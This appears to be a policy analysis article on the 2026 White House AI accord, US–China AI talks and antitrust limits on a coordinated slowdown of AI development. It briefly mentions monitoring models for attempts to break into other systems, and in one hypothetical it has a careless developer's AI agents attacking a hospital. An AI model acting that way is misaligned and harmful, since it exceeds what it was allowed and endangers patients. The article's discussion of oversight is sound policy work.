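On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists as signatories the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

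Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, and to have an internal team check these controls. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and to put an independent committee of its board in charge. The Accord is not legally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it appoints no common auditor and sets no standard test, so two companies could pass very different tests. It does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

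The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reads the Accord as a retreat from the voluntary scheme the president ordered in June, under which the government would examine the most advanced models before release. The Accord relies instead on what he called "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also aim to have met by the January date.

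Four days before the Accord, the White House announced an agreement with China after Trump met President Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a dialogue on super intelligence, with a meeting by November. They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI".

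US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next talks were due during a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit opened, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

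Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own developers report serious incidents, and the two must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September agreement might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

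| Arrangement | Who takes part | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to follow | The company's own word, and its reputation |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No law; dates agreed with the White House |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | A joint announcement |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies under American law | Nothing until Congress passes it |

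No Chinese developer signed the Accord or takes part directly in the dialogue. As of early December 2026, no legal agreement on the pace of AI development bound any company in either country. The 1619 treaty was far stricter and still failed within a few years.

### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

American competition law may forbid some of what Amodei proposes. Judges treat certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide customers, as automatically illegal, whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if developers could verify it.

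A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Suppose two developers agree to hold back their new models for 90 days. They can describe the delay as time for testing, but customers also keep paying for older models during that time, and neither developer has to worry that the other will release a better one.

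Altman argued in September that developers need no exemption from competition law to start work on independent audits, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. Both are probably right, since a company can hire an evaluator on its own, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires competitors to agree. Lawfare has published a proposal that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This guidance would remove a doubt that may deter even lawful cooperation, but it would not clearly cover a joint delay.

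A law avoids the problem of rivals making a deal with each other, because each company is obeying a regulator. Some people would still think the rules favoured the companies that suggested them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and he does not trust the industry to regulate itself.

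The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, the value of the whole Pentagon contract, and few young companies could afford it. The article also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, because a co-founder of a foundation that helped fund METR now works at Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposals to letting the makers of original medicines write the approval rules for generics. It warns that a government with the power to block models would use it against open ones.

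Lawmakers could partly meet this objection by applying the rules only to models above a high level of ability, which small companies rarely build. Open-weight models would be harder to deal with, because a developer cannot withdraw them after a bad test result. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore ban open-weight models at the frontier, however carefully developers had tested them.

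A strong reply in favour of an agreement is that competition does not protect anyone from an accident that spreads beyond the seller's customers. A careless developer's agents can attack a hospital that uses a careful developer's model. Switching suppliers would not protect the hospital, though a supplier's tools may help it recover. In the race model, adding competitors makes this kind of harm more likely.

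People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's statement of 30 November argued for both competition and common standards. OpenAI said that competition gives users choice and stops power from gathering in one organisation, and that common standards keep careful developers from losing out by being careful. The two aims are compatible if the standards cover testing, security and outside evaluators, and leave each company free to choose its prices and customers. They conflict over the speed of development, because these companies compete mainly by offering better models.

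China makes a speed limit harder to design. If every American developer delayed for six weeks and Chinese developers did not, the average gap of seven months would shrink by about a fifth (our arithmetic). If each new American generation waited 90 days longer, the gap could close by the third generation. These figures exaggerate the effect, because developers can do other work while they wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Still, the risk of losing the lead explains why Amodei pairs his slowdown with limits on chips and on copying. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

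Buyers would be worse off if Washington paired a slowdown of American firms with measures to keep Chinese firms behind. A slowdown that applied only to American firms would set their customers back by some months, but it would also bring Chinese models closer, giving those customers a better alternative. If Washington also keeps the Chinese firms behind, the American leaders can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei sees this as a merit, because he wants time for safety work and fears what an authoritarian government would do with the strongest models. Buyers would be worst off if Washington also banned Chinese models, since American developers could then hold back new versions without losing customers to a foreign seller.
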